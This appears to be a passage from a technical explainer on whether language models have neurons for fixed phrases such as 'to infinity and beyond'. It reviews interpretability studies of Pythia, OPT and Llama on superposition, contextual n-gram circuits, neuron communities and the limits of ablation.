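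α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With 5 phrases, α is about 1.2 and b is about −0.4. With 20 phrases, the points are closer together, so α must rise to about 4.5 and b must fall to about −19. Crowding therefore requires large weights to exaggerate small differences and a strongly negative bias to cancel the responses to neighbours.

Gurnee and colleagues found this combination of large input weights and negative biases mainly in the early layers of every Pythia model they studied. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. They also caution that something else could cause the pattern, and that their circle has one detector per phrase, whereas the shared neurons are supposed to be fewer than the phrases they detect. Other researchers challenged the superposition explanation more directly in 2026.

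### Dedicated detectors in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports neurons that look much more like phrase neurons. It studies OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero, and Voita and colleagues could count how often each neuron was active without choosing a threshold.

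They began with single tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if, for some group of one to five tokens, it fired at least 95% of the time each token appeared and at least 95% of its activations were on tokens in the group. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, and most of each layer's tokens were ones that earlier layers had not covered. A neuron's tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

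The "weather" neuron also shows that recognising and completing can overlap. It fires when the model has just read "weather", and its output vector promotes " patterns" and " conditions", which often come next. The same vector lowers the scores of "weather" and its variants. Over 80% of the token detectors likewise suppress the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues think this helps the model remove information about the current token when predicting the next one. This might be related to the loss of token information that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama.

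Voita and colleagues defined detectors more loosely for three-token sequences, or trigrams, allowing a neuron to respond to up to 50 of them under the same 95% conditions. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams they covered jumped sharply at 30 billion parameters. As with tokens, each layer covered mostly new trigrams. Bigrams followed the same broad trend, with neurons in larger models responding to fewer of them.

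A neuron that detects 50 trigrams is less specific than one that detects a single phrase. The definition also doesn't seem to rule out neurons that ignore the first two tokens. Suppose a rare surname appears 30 times in the dataset, after 30 different pairs of words. A neuron that responds to the surname alone would fire every time any of those 30 trigrams appeared, so it would count as a trigram detector. Gurnee and colleagues' controls would reveal this, because they included the same last word after different first words.

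Voita and colleagues, however, were much stricter about what else a neuron could respond to. Neuron 111 in Pythia distinguishes "prime factors" from its controls, but it would fail the OPT test because it responds to many other phrases. Most of the apparent conflict comes from this difference. Gurnee and colleagues showed that neurons that looked dedicated to particular compound words also responded to other phrases, while Voita and colleagues showed that some neurons in OPT respond to only a small set of tokens or trigrams. Both findings can be true, even of the same model, and the 5,351 token detectors are well under 1% of the neurons in the largest OPT model.

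Voita and colleagues also used much less text to look for detectors, a little over 5 million tokens compared with the 300 million that Gurnee and colleagues used to examine neuron 111. A phrase that occurs on average once per 10 million tokens has about a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 5 million. Some of OPT's apparently dedicated neurons might therefore have other, rare triggers that weren't in the sample.

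A survey of neurons could also miss those that respond only to rare phrases. In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, but note that they might respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. If OPT had a neuron that fired only on Buzz's catchphrase, they could easily have classed it as dead.

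The models' designs may explain some of the remaining difference. Pythia uses GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that rarely gives an exact zero, so its neurons have no clear "off" state. Small design choices can also matter. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises its activations at a different point within each layer than the other OPT models do, had no dead neurons and none of the others' sparse responses.

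The studies also differ on the effect of model size. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised at how little the results for compound words changed between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, while Voita and colleagues found more specialised neurons in larger models. But the jump in trigrams came at 30 billion parameters, far above the largest Pythia model in the comparison, so the two studies don't show whether a 30-billion-parameter Pythia model would have dedicated phrase neurons.

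### From two tokens to five

The number of layers is probably not what stops a neuron from recognising a longer phrase. By layer 6, Llama2-7B had joined words that had been artificially split into six pieces. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier experiment with a natural phrase, which translated a model's internal state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. In the first two layers, the translation described Wales the country. By layer 4 it described the title in general, and at layer 6 it described Diana. This is only one example, and a very famous name, but it has about as many tokens as Buzz's line.

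An AND over more words is more fragile, however. For the four words of Buzz's line, the simple version would be

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

If one word is missing, the sum falls from 4 to 3, a loss of 25%, whereas a missing word in "social security" halves the sum. The longer detector therefore tolerates less noise, including the noise that superposition creates. A model could avoid this by recognising "To infinity" at " infinity", passing the result forward, and combining it with "and beyond" at the end. The relays in Llama show that middle positions can pass information forward, but only for pieces of a single word.

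Longer phrases also lose some of the advantage that makes bigrams easy to store together. Only one bigram can end at a given occurrence of " beyond", but "and beyond", "infinity and beyond" and "to infinity and beyond" can all end there. Their detectors would be active together, which is when sharing neurons causes the most trouble.

Longer phrases are also harder to test. There are two ways to keep part of a two-word phrase and change the rest, and Gurnee and colleagues tested both, but a four-word phrase has 2⁴ − 2 = 14. Many of the resulting phrases, such as "to infinity or beyond", are so rare that an experimenter would have to write examples instead of finding them in existing text.

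It is also unclear whether a model gains enough from a long phrase to store it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work in which models' predictions came to follow bigram frequencies and then the frequencies of longer sequences, up to at least five tokens. So models do learn regularities of this length, but they could make such predictions without a neuron for each phrase.

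Feucht and colleagues also tried to list the units that Llama models treat as wholes. They searched text for sequences whose tokens became hard to recover in the early layers. For Llama-3-8b, the list included "thank you for your understanding", which is longer than Buzz's catchphrase. But it also included fragments like "order of the NK", and only 3–5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names. The method also missed nearly all of these words and names in the text. So a model may treat some stock phrases as units, but a phrase's appearance on the list is weak evidence that it does.

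Cheng and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, built a store of short phrases directly into the model. Their module, Engram, uses the last two and the last three tokens at each position to look up vectors in large tables. There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so different phrases sometimes share one. Engram therefore looks up each sequence in several tables that assign rows differently. Two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others, much as "social security" and "prime factors" share neuron A but not B or C.

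A gate then controls how much of the result is added to the residual stream, based on the context. Cheng and colleagues found that it tends to open at the end of fixed phrases and names, such as "By the way" and "Alexander the Great". Engram also treats many variants of a token as the same, including those that differ only in capitalization, so "TO INFINITY AND BEYOND" would be less of a problem for it than for an ordinary tokenizer.

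In Engram, Cheng and colleagues kept the total size of the tables fixed and gave some of the space to four-token sequences, and the model did slightly worse. They think this took space away from shorter sequences, which are more common, and that four-token sequences might help in larger tables. A network with a limited number of neurons may face a similar trade-off, in which case Buzz's whole line would be a poor candidate for its own neuron.

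Some current models use this kind of lookup. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in two of its layers, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes experiments with similar tables of short n-grams. In a model with three-token lookups, the sequence " infinity", " and", " beyond" would retrieve its own combination of rows at the last token. Searching only the MLP neurons for Buzz's catchphrase could then miss part of the mechanism that recognises it.

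## German trigrams in Pythia: a phrase that depends on its context

The studies of compound words dealt only with wording, but a catchphrase also has a speaker. The closest case that researchers have studied in detail involves German. Gurnee and colleagues had used sparse probes to find a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to German text. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, that this neuron helps the model complete particular German trigrams, even though it is active on German text in general.

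### Removing the German signal

The neuron is number 669 in layer 3 of a six-layer model. Quirke and colleagues recorded 10,000 of its activations on German text from the European Parliament and 10,000 on English text, then trained a probe to predict the language from the neuron's activation alone. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, a measure that falls when the probe misses German text or labels English text as German.

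They then ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text. This disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, because later layers may depend on the neuron's usual activation even when the text isn't German. They measured the effect using the model's loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On German text, ablating the neuron raised the loss by over 10%. A 10% rise would lower a token's probability from 10% to about 8%.

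The loss more than doubled on 189 German trigrams. Doubling the loss squares the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so a probability of 50% would drop to 25%.

However, Quirke and colleagues chose these trigrams because they depend on the neuron. They searched German text for places where ablating the neuron did a lot of damage and kept the trigrams that the intact model predicted well. They also checked each trigram after 20 random common German tokens, to make sure the effect didn't come from the topic of the original passage. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked the trigrams and that the results don't describe German trigrams in general.

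Choosing trigrams that the model predicted well also makes the percentages look more dramatic. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.0 on a trigram and from 3.0 to 3.3 on an ordinary German token. The increases are 100% and 10%, but the absolute increases, 0.5 and 0.3, are much closer.

### How the neuron helps with a trigram it doesn't represent

Quirke and colleagues separated the German neuron's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later layers. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but fixed all later components' activations at their values from a normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and fixed the later components' activations at their values from a run in which the neuron was ablated.

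Both effects mattered for German text as a whole. The direct effect is a general preference for German. Quirke and colleagues compared the neuron's output vector with 188 common tokens from each language and found that the neuron strongly promotes the German tokens and has almost no direct effect on the English ones. This fixed preference can't explain how the model completes a particular trigram.

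For the trigrams, most of the damage came through later layers, partly because Quirke and colleagues kept only trigrams for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect. The result still shows that the model has what they call a contextual n-gram circuit, in which neurons in later layers detect the start of the trigram and promote its last token, but only if the German neuron is active.

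Suppose the tokenizer splits the German word "Vorschlag" ("proposal") into "Vor", "sch" and "lag". Let x and y be 1 if the last two tokens are "Vor" and "sch", and let g be 1 if the German neuron is active. An idealised detector would compute

a = ReLU(x + y + g − 2)

and use its output vector to promote "lag". Its activation is 1 if both tokens are in place and the text is German. Ablating the German neuron sets g to 0, so the activation falls to 0 even though both tokens are still there. The prediction of "lag" gets worse, but the German neuron doesn't represent "Vorschlag". It is active before countless other German words too, and contains no information about which one is coming.

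This formula simplifies the real circuit. Quirke and colleagues note that the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons, so a is better thought of as a signal spread over several of them. They didn't find one neuron per trigram, even with the German neuron contributing.

### The model learned the trigrams first

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part of the circuit formed. The model learned almost all of the trigrams around checkpoint 10. The German neuron mostly formed at the same time, but ablating it had a negligible effect on the trigrams before checkpoint 30. The effect then grew gradually over the rest of training. On German text in general, the damage from ablation rose from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100.

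Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, one that a model builds from parts that already work separately. It isn't clear why the model built this circuit, since predictions of the trigrams barely improved. In the "Vorschlag" example, "Vor" followed by "sch" is already a strong sign of German, so a separate German signal seems redundant. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the circuit reduces interference from superposition, because requiring a German signal would stop the trigram detectors from responding weakly to unrelated text in other languages.

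Whatever the reason, a trained model can depend on a signal that it did not need earlier in training. "To infinity and" makes " beyond" easy to predict whoever is speaking, but ablating a neuron for Buzz might still damage the prediction if the model had come to depend on that neuron.

A neuron can also carry a signal that the model hardly uses. At some point in training, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Many of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on either language. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that ablating neurons that were highly active on literary prose improved the style of the model's own writing. So a neuron that is reliably active when Buzz speaks may do little to produce his speech, or may even hinder it.

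### Mistaking a speaker neuron for a phrase neuron

Now suppose that we ablate a neuron and the model gets worse at predicting " beyond" in Buzz's line. The neuron might represent the catchphrase, but it might also represent Buzz, film dialogue or the four words regardless of who says them. The table shows the simplest expectation for each type of neuron if the model uses it when predicting these texts:

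| Text | Buzz neuron ablated | Film-dialogue neuron ablated | Wording neuron ablated | Catchphrase neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzz says his catchphrase | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Buzz says something else | worse | worse | no change | no change |
| Another film character says the catchphrase | no change | worse | worse | no change |
| A song contains the same words | no change | no change | worse | no change |

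An experiment that covers only the first row can't distinguish the four neurons. The two most useful controls are Buzz's other lines, such as "There seems to be no sign of intelligent life anywhere", and the catchphrase spoken by someone else.

For the second control, a character from an unrelated story would be a better choice than Woody. Woody shouts "To infinity and beyond!" near the end of *Toy Story* while holding on to Buzz, so a Buzz neuron could easily be active. Even with an unrelated character, a model might still treat the line as a quotation from Buzz.

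The first control can mislead if we only compare how much ablation damages each line. Ablating the German neuron did far more damage to the selected trigrams than to German text in general. Ablating a Buzz neuron could likewise damage the catchphrase far more than his other lines, because later layers use the neuron as a condition for completing the catchphrase. The neuron still wouldn't be specific to the phrase. Activations would help to distinguish a Buzz neuron from a catchphrase neuron. A Buzz neuron should be active throughout his speech, including lines where ablating it makes little difference, while a catchphrase neuron should be quiet until the catchphrase is at least likely.

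Artificially activating the neuron can also separate the two, but the results are easy to misread too. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) looked for a neuron that makes a chatbot character called Sam more emotionally distant. They compared activations on eight pairs of guarded and eager replies and chose a neuron in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. When they increased its activation, three language models gave Sam an average distance rating of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 1.1 without the intervention and at most 2.0 for equally strong changes to random neurons in the same layer.

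When asked for 9 times 6, the more distant Sam sometimes replied, "Who cares about math". The same intervention also made him noncommittal about invitations, which suggests that the neuron affects his attitude and that the words follow from it. If the reply were Sam's catchphrase, someone who saw only that reply could think the neuron produced the phrase itself. Chawla and Dhiman also tested a neuron that an online catalogue had labelled "Partner". By contrast, it inserted words such as "partner" without making Sam behave like one.

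A chance discovery of a Buzz-like neuron would also be weak evidence, because many neurons can change who a model claims to be. The website *Neuron Persona Library* documents an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 replies, about 4% of the total, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. So a researcher could probably find a neuron that makes a model sound a bit like a space ranger without learning anything about how the model normally represents Buzz.

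### What a signal for Buzz might look like

Later work on how models track context gives some idea of which of these neurons to expect. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over much of the preceding text. Together, their effect on a neuron is roughly a weighted sum,

p₁c(t₁) + p₂c(t₂) + … + pₙc(tₙ)

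where c(t) is how strongly a token t pushes the neuron up or down, and p is a weight that depends on the token's position. For neuron 704, tokens like "BBC" and "favour" push one way and tokens like "Texas" and "color" push the other, so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. Gibson's method identified hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text in this way.

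A sum like this could easily produce a neuron for *Toy Story*, with "Woody", "Buzz" and "ranger" all adding to its activation. The neuron would be much worse at identifying the speaker, because when Buzz and Woody take turns speaking, the surrounding words hardly change from one line to the next. It would be about as active for Woody's lines as for Buzz's. To tell them apart, the model would have to connect each line to the name of its speaker.

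Models have signals that switch on when a character is speaking, though the clearest example is a sparse autoencoder feature rather than a neuron. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a small number of active features. The model was prompted to respond normally, to write stories, or to play one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. One feature stayed active over continuous stretches of character speech. It appeared in every story and in at least 97% of the samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% for the teacher and 4% of the model's normal responses. Suppressing it made the characters simpler and more like an AI assistant in how they sounded.

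This feature resembles the film-dialogue neuron in the table. Suppressing it might well make a model less likely to produce Buzz's line, but it would also make lines from a dog less likely. Danilov and colleagues found features that were more specific to each character, such as "teacher" and "young child", but characters often shared them, and most had similar effects when the researchers activated them in the model's normal responses. A model might therefore represent Buzz by combining features for "toy", "astronaut" and "heroic", without a feature specific to him.

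The neuron-level evidence points to large groups. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found 4,157 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to be more active on text that reads like a story. They ablated all of these neurons together and measured the increase in loss on 394 short texts that people had rated for how story-like they were. The correlation between the rating and the increase was 0.65, compared with about zero for random sets of the same size. The ablation would presumably also increase the loss on a story containing Buzz's catchphrase, but that wouldn't mean these neurons represent the catchphrase.

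Newer work suggests that a model's representation of a language is less concentrated than it looked in the smallest Pythia model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a single direction to a model's internal state can change the language it writes in, but removing the direction doesn't fully suppress the language. The model seems to have backup representations of the language, as the larger Pythia model may have for French, and models could have them for speakers too.

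Researchers could instead ablate groups of neurons and measure the effect of each group on every type of text. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) does this to address a similar confusion, between a culture and the language its members speak. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating only the culture neurons that weren't also specific to a language did about 76% as much damage to performance on text about the culture as ablating all the culture neurons.

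A similar experiment could identify one group of neurons that respond to Buzz across all his lines and another that respond to "to infinity and beyond" across all its speakers. Neurons that belong to both groups would need a closer look before being counted as representing the catchphrase, because some might be polysemantic and respond to Buzz and to the phrase separately. A neuron that responds only when Buzz says the phrase might be in neither group, because it would not activate on most of his other lines or on most uses of the phrase by other speakers. Finding it would require searching for the combination directly.

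## The phrase "each other" in Llama: completion by a group of neurons

Quirke and colleagues showed that later layers of Pythia complete German trigrams, but they didn't list the neurons responsible. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues published a way to find and list groups of neurons like these, and ran it on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One group of six neurons makes the model more likely to write "each" where "each other" fits.

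Shilov and colleagues call these groups neuron communities. The neurons in a community are often in different layers, but they repeatedly matter together for the same kind of prediction. The researchers first looked for neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts, without starting from a list of phrases, and then examined what those prompts had in common.

### Finding neurons that matter together

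Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, far too many to test every possible group of six. Shilov and colleagues first estimated which neurons mattered on each of 10 million prompts. Half came from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, with some smaller sources added. They looked only at the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token, and gave every neuron an attribution score:

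score = | h × ∂(log p)/∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The derivative is the rate at which log p changes with the activation, so multiplying it by h estimates how much log p would change if the activation fell to zero. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the score is 0.6. Removing that neuron should lower p to about 55% of its original value, if the derivative stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Because the score uses the absolute value, neurons that lower p can score as highly as neurons that raise it.

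Shilov and colleagues checked the score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht, Haklay and colleagues had identified by another method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). Llama uses these neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 on ordinary sums, and 14 of the 15 that the earlier study linked to weekdays.

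For every prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, then counted how often each pair of neurons made the list together. Some neurons make the list so often that they coincide with almost every other neuron, so the raw count means little. They therefore linked two neurons only if the pair coincided on at least five prompts and at least 8 standard deviations more often than expected by chance. For example, if two neurons each make the list on 1% of the 10 million prompts, they should coincide about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so they would need to coincide about 1,260 times to be linked.

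The links form a network, and an algorithm called Leiden divides it into groups. The version that Shilov and colleagues used tries to maximise the sum, over all groups, of

(total weight of the links in the group) − γ × (number of pairs in the group)

A link's weight is its number of standard deviations, and the researchers choose the constant γ. At γ = 256, a group of six neurons adds to the total only if the average link weight across its 15 pairs is above 256. A higher γ therefore gives smaller, more tightly linked groups. No single value suited every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons that were on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

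### Three tests for a group

Neurons that matter on the same prompts may still be doing unrelated jobs, and the attribution score is only an estimate. Shilov and colleagues therefore switched neurons off on new prompts and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum is over every token t in the vocabulary, where p(t) is the token's normal probability and q(t) is its probability after the intervention. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, the divergence is 0.

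For a sense of scale, suppose "each" normally has a probability of 0.81, and we lump all other tokens together. If "each" falls to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.2, and if it falls to 0.25, the divergence is about 0.7. Shilov and colleagues used these two values as thresholds:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
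| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The third test, layer necessity, requires that the layers' neurons matter to the prediction. Some layers contribute almost nothing to a particular prediction, so switching off nearly all their neurons changes little. Without the third test, any group of neurons in such a layer would pass the second test, for sufficiency.

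"Sufficient" here means only that the group can replace the other neurons in its own layers, apart from the always-on ones. Attention in every layer and the MLP blocks outside the chosen layers stay intact, and the group couldn't produce the prediction without the rest of the model. The threshold is also fairly generous, since a group can pass even if the prediction loses more than a third of its probability.

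### Six neurons for "each other"

Given the text "farmers often come together to help", Llama predicts "each" with 81% probability. When Shilov and colleagues switched off the "each other" community, the top prediction became "their", at 67%. The community's six neurons are in five layers between layers 12 and 29.

"Their" is a sensible continuation, because farmers can help their neighbours, so the ablation removed a preference for one phrase and left the model's English intact. Shilov and colleagues also report that the community of neurons promotes "each" only when it is part of "each other". The community shouldn't be what produces "each" in a sentence about giving each farmer a tractor.

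The neurons complete the phrase in the sense that they promote the next token, but that token is "each", so neither word of "each other" has appeared when they act. The equivalent for Buzz Lightyear would be a group of neurons that promotes "To" at the opening quotation mark when "To infinity and beyond!" is coming, but not when Buzz is about to say "To be honest". The experiment doesn't cover the step from "each" to " other". The model might use quite different neurons for that step, or hardly need any special ones, because " other" is already likely after "help each".

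The group may also represent a broader idea than the phrase, that several people do the same thing to one another. The farmers prompt suggests this idea with its plural subject, the word "together" and the verb "help". Neurons that respond to the idea would promote "each" in the right places without representing the words "each other". We could test this by removing the six neurons on a text that continues with "one another". If "one" also becomes less likely, the neurons probably represent the broader idea. If "one" is unaffected or becomes more likely, that would be evidence that they represent the exact phrase.

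Shilov and colleagues don't report such a test. Their published evidence for this community is the farmers example and the statement that the community distinguishes between uses of "each". They don't report how many occurrences of "each other" depend on the community, or whether all six neurons are needed.

### Six votes for a vowel

They did investigate both questions for another six-neuron community. This Llama community promotes words that start with a vowel after "an", so it acts one token later than GPT-2's " an" neuron, which helps to predict "an" itself. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial", at 33%, which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

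The community is highly specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency ended in the article "an". To measure how much of the behaviour it covers, Shilov and colleagues also took a random sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Switching off all of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers except the six and the always-on neurons gave a median of only 0.053.

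Removing the community made little difference on a few prompts. Shilov and colleagues mention common expressions, such as "to give you an", which the model continues with "example". Other parts of the model can evidently complete that expression without the general signal for vowels. So a neuron that usually helps to predict " beyond" might be unnecessary in Buzz's line, because the line is a stock phrase.

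Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six neurons, on 100 prompts where the full community had passed. The table gives the mean KL divergence for some of these combinations. L14 is short for the community's neuron in layer 14, and so on:

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except L14 and L5 | 0.65 |
| All except L14, L5 and L12 | 2.20 |
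| Only L14 and L5 | 0.07 |
| Only L5 and L12 | about 0.2 |
| Only L14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14 alone provides most of the group's effect on completing "each other", yet the other five neurons complete the phrase almost perfectly without it. L5 and L12 together can compensate for losing the other four. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly substitute for one another.

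Redundancy of this sort can appear even when the neurons' effects simply add up, because probabilities level off near 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of a vowel word, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −3 without the group, and that each of the six neurons adds 1.5. With all six active, the probability of a vowel word is 99.8%. Removing any one neuron barely changes the probability, lowering it to 98.9%, but removing three lowers it to 82%, and removing all six lowers it to 5%.

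The subset experiment turned off all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, so it shows how the six neurons compensate for each other when the rest can't contribute. In the intact model, the other neurons might provide further backup, or they might counteract the six. Results on the 8,000 prompts suggest the second. Removing nearly everything in the six layers, including the community, gave a median divergence of 3.15, compared with 4.99 from removing the community alone. The other neurons seem to increase the divergence once the community is gone.

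Another community is more sensitive to the loss of a single neuron. Its seven neurons help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from a mention of the file "Delta.exe". Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An ordinary search that ablated one neuron at a time could easily have found this neuron but missed every member of the vowel community.

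The copying group can also mislead researchers studying catchphrases. If Buzz said his line earlier in the prompt, the model can copy it, and neurons that help with any repeated name or expression may look like neurons for the catchphrase.

### When ablation gives the wrong answer

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why removing one component at a time can fail. Suppose components A and B both feed into C. If C needs both of them (an AND gate), corrupting either one changes the output. If C needs only one (an OR gate), corrupting either one alone changes nothing, because the other still works. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run has the opposite weakness, since restoring A alone brings back the output of an OR gate but not of an AND gate.

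*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to larger circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and components whose effects add. It proves that corrupting components can't recover every part of an OR gate, and that restoring them can't recover every part of an AND gate. A catchphrase could well involve both kinds of gate. Detecting "To infinity and" requires several words together, like the AND that Gurnee and colleagues proposed for "social security", while several neurons might each be able to promote " beyond" once those words appear. To find all the neurons involved, experimenters would need to remove neurons in some runs and restore them in others.

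Ablation can also understate a neuron's role because later components respond to the loss, an effect known as self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied it in four models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the signal in one or two neurons that were important for the verdict, on a scale where λ = 1 is the normal signal and λ = −1 is the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Between these points, a later component's contribution to the verdict was roughly a straight line:

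contribution = own + γλ

In this formula, γ is a fixed number for each component and is unrelated to the γ in the search for communities. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 had a clearly negative γ. These "counterweights" always oppose the signal, but less strongly when it weakens. If a phrase neuron has counterweights, ablating it also reduces their opposition, so the measured damage is smaller than the neuron's own contribution.

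The same scale shows that setting an activation to zero is a crude way to remove information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement would move it further from its usual value on false statements, to λ = 2, doubling the signal for "true" instead of removing it. Shilov and colleagues set activations to zero in all three of their tests.

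A large effect can also be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the right capital from two options and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero shrank the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no such effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the gap hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they couldn't have carried much information about any particular capital. Setting them to zero made the model work less well because it removed a signal that the model always received.

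This is less of a worry for the vowel community, because a constant signal would be unlikely to matter almost exclusively after "an". For "each other", one could check this by replacing the six activations with values from similar prompts where the phrase doesn't fit. If the model still predicted "each", the neurons probably don't carry information about the phrase.

Yavuz also tested how large a group of neurons is needed, using two-step questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer Scar, the model must first work out that the main character is Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only for the main character. For most questions, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba.

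Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The full group worked in 28 question-model pairs, and in 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was initially less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after looking at some of the results.

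To rule out a role for a neuron in Buzz's line, researchers would therefore need to remove the neuron along with its likely substitutes, and also test whether restoring it helps while the substitutes are still removed.

### How much of the model these groups explain

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities with at most 128 neurons each. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% when they required one community to pass across at least four layers, and 3.3% for at least twelve. Even a community that passes across twelve layers only partly explains the prediction, because the explanation covers only the MLP neurons in those layers.

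Some of the coverage may be luck, since testing many groups gives many chances for one to pass. To estimate how much, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups while preserving each group's size and layers. In a comparison based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.91% of new prompts and the real ones 9.94%. Shuffled groups may pass because some neurons, like the one for copying, can have a large effect without the neurons they are usually grouped with.

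Searching for phrase neurons by activation alone may be unreliable. In the same comparison, Shilov and colleagues built communities from the most active neurons in each layer, ignoring the gradient, and coverage was only 2.72%, slightly worse than for the shuffled groups.

Other evidence suggests that most important neurons don't recur from one prompt to the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Neurons selected on at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the typical example's selection.

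This conflicts less with the communities than it seems to. In these models, a selection of 10% of the neurons contains about 23,000 to 35,000, so 4% of it is still around 900 to 1,400 neurons. Removing one task's recurring neurons damaged that task much more than removing another task's did. Li and Subramani also grouped their examples by task, and a task like answering science questions can involve many different computations. Shilov and colleagues grouped prompts by the neurons they shared, which makes repetition easier to find but leaves about 90% of prompts without a community.

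Phrases feature heavily in the communities they did find. Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, classify 5,281 communities that had each passed on at least ten new prompts. It put 42.3% of them in a class called "common phrases", more than in any other class. But the class combines four labels:

| Label | What the community does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | completes the same expression every time | "each other", "take into account" |
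| Trigger family | promotes one token after several related words | "in" after "increase" or "rise" |
| Word and its complement | chooses what follows one word | "of", "for" or "to" after "demand" |
| Content word | chooses a word that the meaning requires | "goal" or "aim" |

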